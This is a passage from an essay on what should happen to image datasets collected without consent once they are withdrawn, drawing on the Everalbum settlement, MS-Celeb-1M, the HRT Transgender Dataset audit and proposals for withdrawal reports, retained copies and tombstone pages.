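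The FTC made the settlement final in May 2021. Everalbum had to delete the photographs and videos of users who had closed their accounts, the faceprints of users who had not expressly agreed to them, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The order treated the models as gains from the photographs that the company should not keep.

The regulator needed to know which photographs had gone into which datasets, and which datasets had gone into which models. That can be traced without finding anyone's face in the weights, despite the entanglement inside the model. But the entanglement makes the remedy imprecise, since deleting a model also destroys whatever it learned from people who had agreed to the use of their pictures.

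Everalbum held the photographs, the datasets and the models itself, so an order to one company could cover all three. Nobody has a comparable overview of MS-Celeb-1M. People have downloaded models trained on it, and some have probably fine-tuned them and put them into products without recording where the weights came from. The dataset may well be "impossible to trace" in those products in practice, mainly because the records are missing.

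## What should be done with a dataset that ought not to be used?

The dataset's creators should stop distributing it, publish their reasons and tell everyone known to have a copy. It is harder to decide whether anyone should keep a copy afterwards. The woman in the street photograph may want every copy destroyed, but a researcher who suspects that the company's pedestrian detector misses people in wheelchairs will want to see the photographs it was trained on, including the woman's.

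### Erasure and evidence

In their 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen argue for keeping such datasets as evidence. They had spent two years studying image datasets and disliked much of what they found, including ImageNet's classification of a child in sunglasses as a "failure, loser, non-starter". In January 2019, about 1.2 million of ImageNet's pictures of people became inaccessible, with only a maintenance notice on the website. Crawford and Paglen understood why removals like this might look like a victory, but argued that developers had already built systems with such collections, and that taking the pictures away removed "an important forensic method" for understanding those systems.

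Crawford and Paglen's own work depended on access to ImageNet. They trained a program called ImageNet Roulette on the dataset's pictures of people. Visitors to its website uploaded a photograph and got back one of the dataset's labels, often an insulting one. The demonstration was effective, but it also used strangers' photographs again without asking them. Crawford and Paglen left open how researchers could study such data without adding to the harm.

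For the people in the pictures, a more basic problem is finding out that they are there. *From Human to Data to Dataset* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2023) examined 125 image and video datasets made from public material. The creators of only two mentioned consent, and for one of those they had asked the copyright holders, who may not be the people shown. Three datasets offered a way to have images removed. Anyone could download 75 of the datasets without filling in a form, so their creators probably have no list of who holds copies.

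Scheuerman and co-authors call the two obstacles awareness and control. They imagine Jordan, a photographer who posts pictures of weddings and concerts on Flickr. Researchers copy the pictures into datasets for face detection, gender classification and beauty rating. A wedding guest who objected would first have to learn that these datasets exist, then find each one and everything made from it.

People who may appear in a dataset also need evidence of what it contained, because if it disappears completely, nobody can tell them whether they were in it. The search tool exposing.ai partly solves this by matching Flickr usernames against six face datasets. It helps people who posted pictures themselves more than people who merely appear in them, but it shows that a record can be useful without displaying anyone's face.

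### What response-ability would require

Thylstrup's general claim is that some duty continues after deletion. The practical steps below are inferences from that claim, not her instructions.

The lab in the street-photograph example would tell the woman about the face collection as well as its own takedown. It would also write to the people who had downloaded her picture. If another derivative turned up two years later, the lab would deal with it rather than just point to its old notice. The company would find out whether its detector had used the photographs and tell her if she asked. The student with the old hard drive would check what the files were before using them or passing them on.

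To do any of this, somebody has to know what was in the dataset and where it went. Response-ability therefore seems to require keeping some records, though not necessarily the photographs.

### An audit of the HRT Transgender Dataset

Keyes and Austin came close to doing this in practice in *Feeling fixes*, though they describe their approach as an ethic of care. Keyes and Austin, who are both trans, audited a dataset of more than a million images of 38 trans people, taken from YouTube videos that recorded the effects of hormone treatment over a year or more. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington had made the dataset to help face-recognition systems recognize people despite such changes. The lead researcher had publicly worried that terrorists might take hormones to cross the US border undetected.

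After critical press coverage in 2017, the laboratory removed its page about the dataset. The lead researcher told journalists that the team had shared only links to the videos, and had stopped in 2014. Keyes and Austin obtained about 90 emails through a public-records request and found that the team was still giving people access in 2017. In April 2021, the dataset's address still led to a folder of complete video files, with no password required.

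The team had approved all 16 recorded requests for the data, which came from 15 institutions in seven countries. The few recipients who answered Keyes and Austin confirmed that nobody had asked them to destroy their copies. One had requested the data as a doctoral student and, after becoming a professor, apparently gave it to his own students. Another, who was also trans, had felt uneasy about the dataset and decided not to use it.

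Keyes and Austin hadn't collected the data themselves, so they then had to decide whether they owed anything to the people in the videos. They compared themselves to someone who can swim and sees a child drowning. They knew about the harm and could do something about it, so they thought they should. They reconstructed 29 of the videos, found names, email addresses or other contact details in 17 cases, and notified seven people, none of whom replied.

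We can't know what that silence meant. Some of the addresses may no longer have worked, and some of the people may have preferred not to think about it. The auditors had to identify people to offer them information, and the dataset was dangerous partly because people in it could be identified. Here the auditors cite Thylstrup's earlier article, *Data Out of Place* (2019), on the "intimate link" between processed images and their origins.

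Without the surviving emails and video links, Keyes and Austin could not have checked the team's account or written to anyone. The university had only fragments of email from before 2014. But the folder of videos didn't need to be open to everybody for them to do their work.

### Dividing up the work

Peng and colleagues want to make this kind of care routine in research. They separate blame from responsibility, so people who did not cause a harm may still have a duty to reduce it if they are well placed to. Their argument resembles the drowning-child argument, but they assign tasks to particular groups.

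Dataset creators would write licences that clearly cover models as well as images. They would keep the documentation somewhere permanent and make any retraction visible wherever copies or derivatives remain. They could list the kinds of derivative they allow and require permission for the rest. For risky data, they would decide each access request individually. Users would follow the terms, consider whether the data suited their purpose, and name the dataset clearly in their papers.

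Conferences would require authors to justify their choice of data and check whether anyone had withdrawn it. At present reviewers often lack the information to enforce such a rule. Peng's team found that only six of 60 sampled papers gave a source for the dataset, such as a web address, and that none of 38 datasets had a permanent identifier. Better citation would help but would not be enough, because some recent face-recognition papers name their data, acknowledge that Microsoft withdrew the original and use it anyway.

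Creators told Peng and his co-authors that making datasets already earns little recognition, and that extra duties might put people off. The team accepts this tension and suggests rewarding dataset work better. That is reasonable for a professor with an active lab, but it doesn't help much when the creator has left, as Microsoft said had happened with MS-Celeb-1M, and an institution would have to take over the duties.

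Some stewardship takes little work. In 2019, twelve years after the release of Labeled Faces in the Wild, its website gained a warning against using the dataset to show that a commercial system worked. Reviewing every request for access, or tracing every derivative, would take far more. The recommendations also depend on goodwill, and Peng and his colleagues leave it to others to address malicious users and harms outside research.

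### The FaceFeels example

Luccioni and colleagues focus on the point when a dataset is withdrawn. They want its creators to publish a report with six parts: the reasons for withdrawal, a plan for carrying it out and limiting its effects, a way to appeal, a timetable, rules for any remaining copies, and a check when researchers submit papers. With this check, conferences could reject work that uses withdrawn data without approval.

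They illustrate this with an invented dataset called FaceFeels. A lab has collected six million images of faces from the internet to train software to recognize emotions. Anyone with a university email address could apply to download it, and the lab kept the addresses but didn't ask applicants what they wanted the data for. The lab now decides to withdraw FaceFeels because the people pictured never consented and scientists disagree about whether anyone can read emotions from faces.

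The lab emails everyone who applied for access, explains the decision and asks them to stop using the dataset. It also finds a copy on another site and gives the administrators 30 days to replace it with a notice linking to the report. Users have 30 days to request an extension or other exception, and the lab answers within 15 days. It closes its own download page 30 days after the announcement. The lab keeps one complete copy for approved researchers who study fairness or audit existing systems, and refuses access to anyone who wants to train face- or emotion-recognition software.

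This is much better than what Microsoft did, but the people in the pictures have almost no part in it. The lab writes to the users, and the appeals process is for users whose work the withdrawal disrupts. The example includes no process for a person who wants to know whether her face is in the retained copy, or who wants it removed. The lab also doesn't list derivative datasets, although this is part of the general framework. The 30-day delay is also risky when the complaint is about consent, because it gives people a month to make another copy. Luccioni and her co-authors do say that timetables should account for continuing harm, so a lab could stop downloads at once and still allow time for appeals.

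Luccioni and her colleagues also propose giving datasets digital object identifiers (DOIs), which are permanent references whose attached information can change. A dataset's DOI could lead to the withdrawal report after the data had been removed, whereas visitors to DukeMTMC's old address got an error. They cite research that found DOIs for only about 3% of computer-vision datasets. They also want a leading conference or professional society to run a central repository of withdrawal reports, where people other than the creators could report problems.

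These procedures answer part of the complaint that, under response-ability, no one in particular holds the duty and it never ends. The lab has to send its emails and answer appeals by a certain date, and a conference has to check each submission. The discovery of a new derivative can trigger another limited task. The duty as a whole stays open, but people can complete particular parts of it or fail to. Luccioni and her co-authors note that if a US company publicly promises to follow the framework, regulators could generally enforce that promise. They also acknowledge that private copies and commercial models that leave no public record remain largely out of reach.

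### Should anyone keep a copy?

The people in FaceFeels could fairly object that the lab is still holding photographs it should never have taken. Luccioni and her colleagues argue that withdrawn datasets have value as research objects, legal evidence and historical records. Restricting access reduces the harm, though a copy can still leak. If the lab controlled access, it would also be deciding who may investigate its own mistake, so an independent library or archive would be a better keeper.

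The keeper could also store only a list of file fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each image file. An auditor could then confirm that a particular file had been in the dataset without the keeper storing any faces. A researcher who needs to know why a detector fails on certain people would still need the photographs, but it seems reasonable to keep those only for a specific investigation, with a date for reviewing the decision. For some material, such as the child abuse images found through LAION-5B, even a locked research copy would be hard to defend.

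Existing practice is uneven. Curty (2025), in *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife*, searched for retracted research datasets and found 13 records that contained actual data. All 13 had a notice on their pages, and 12 had the retraction in their titles, but only one repository, OpenICPSR, blocked downloads. Because her search relied on words such as "retracted", it would have missed datasets that creators removed silently, so practice in general is probably worse than these records suggest.

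The reasons given in those notices concerned scientific quality, for which Curty prefers "retraction over removal". Bad measurements can stay available for checking if everyone can see that they are bad. She treats datasets that involve legal violations or risks to people differently. Guidance from two scholarly publishing groups, FORCE11 and the Committee on Publication Ethics, recommends removing such datasets and leaving a "tombstone" page to show that they once existed.

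However, the guidance would omit the reasons for deletion from the tombstone. Scheuerman and colleagues want creators to announce their reasons publicly, contact known users and the makers of derivatives, and build a tool for flagging derivatives that still contain the data. They have the better argument about giving reasons, because a sentence explaining that the people pictured had not consented would rarely expose any of them and would give later researchers a reason to stop using the data.

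Planning for withdrawal is easier before any data is collected. In *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) present a dataset for testing software that detects faked videos. They paid 496 people to record themselves, and the consent form explained the risks, the planned release of the data and how to withdraw. Researchers will get access only after their institution has been checked and they have signed an agreement on how they use the data. The creators should therefore know whom to contact if something goes wrong.

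Withdrawing could still be complicated. BabelFake contains about 380,000 fake clips, or roughly 765 for each participant, and many combine one participant's video with another's face or voice. If one person withdrew, the creators would have to find every clip made from her recordings, including those that also use other people's, and ask every licensed user to do the same. Removing the clips' influence from models already trained on them, known as unlearning, would be harder.

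### When deletion is the wrong

In all these cases somebody has a good reason to want the data gone. Thylstrup's later work also considers cases where deleting data may be wrong. Her Data Loss project is about the disappearance of data. In April 2025 she and Richard Ovenden, who runs Oxford University's Bodleian Libraries, published an essay in The New York Times about data that the US government had deleted.

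At first this seems to conflict with the 2022 article. Uploading a copy of MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site spreads photographs that people never agreed to share, but uploading a copy of a deleted public-health dataset may rescue information that people need.

The two positions are compatible if the 2022 argument is about the duties of those who hold data, and not a claim that traces are always bad. A government that deletes records people rely on still owes them an explanation, just as a lab does when it deletes photographs it should never have collected. But the term "remains" covers both harmful copies and rescued ones, so it gives no basis for deciding which to keep.

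A rule for deciding would have to start with whether the people affected agreed to the record, depend on it, and can get an answer from whoever holds it. These considerations will sometimes conflict. The children in the Danish referrals never agreed to become training data, and some may want every trace of those records erased. Another child might one day want to know why officials placed her outside her home, which the referral would help explain.
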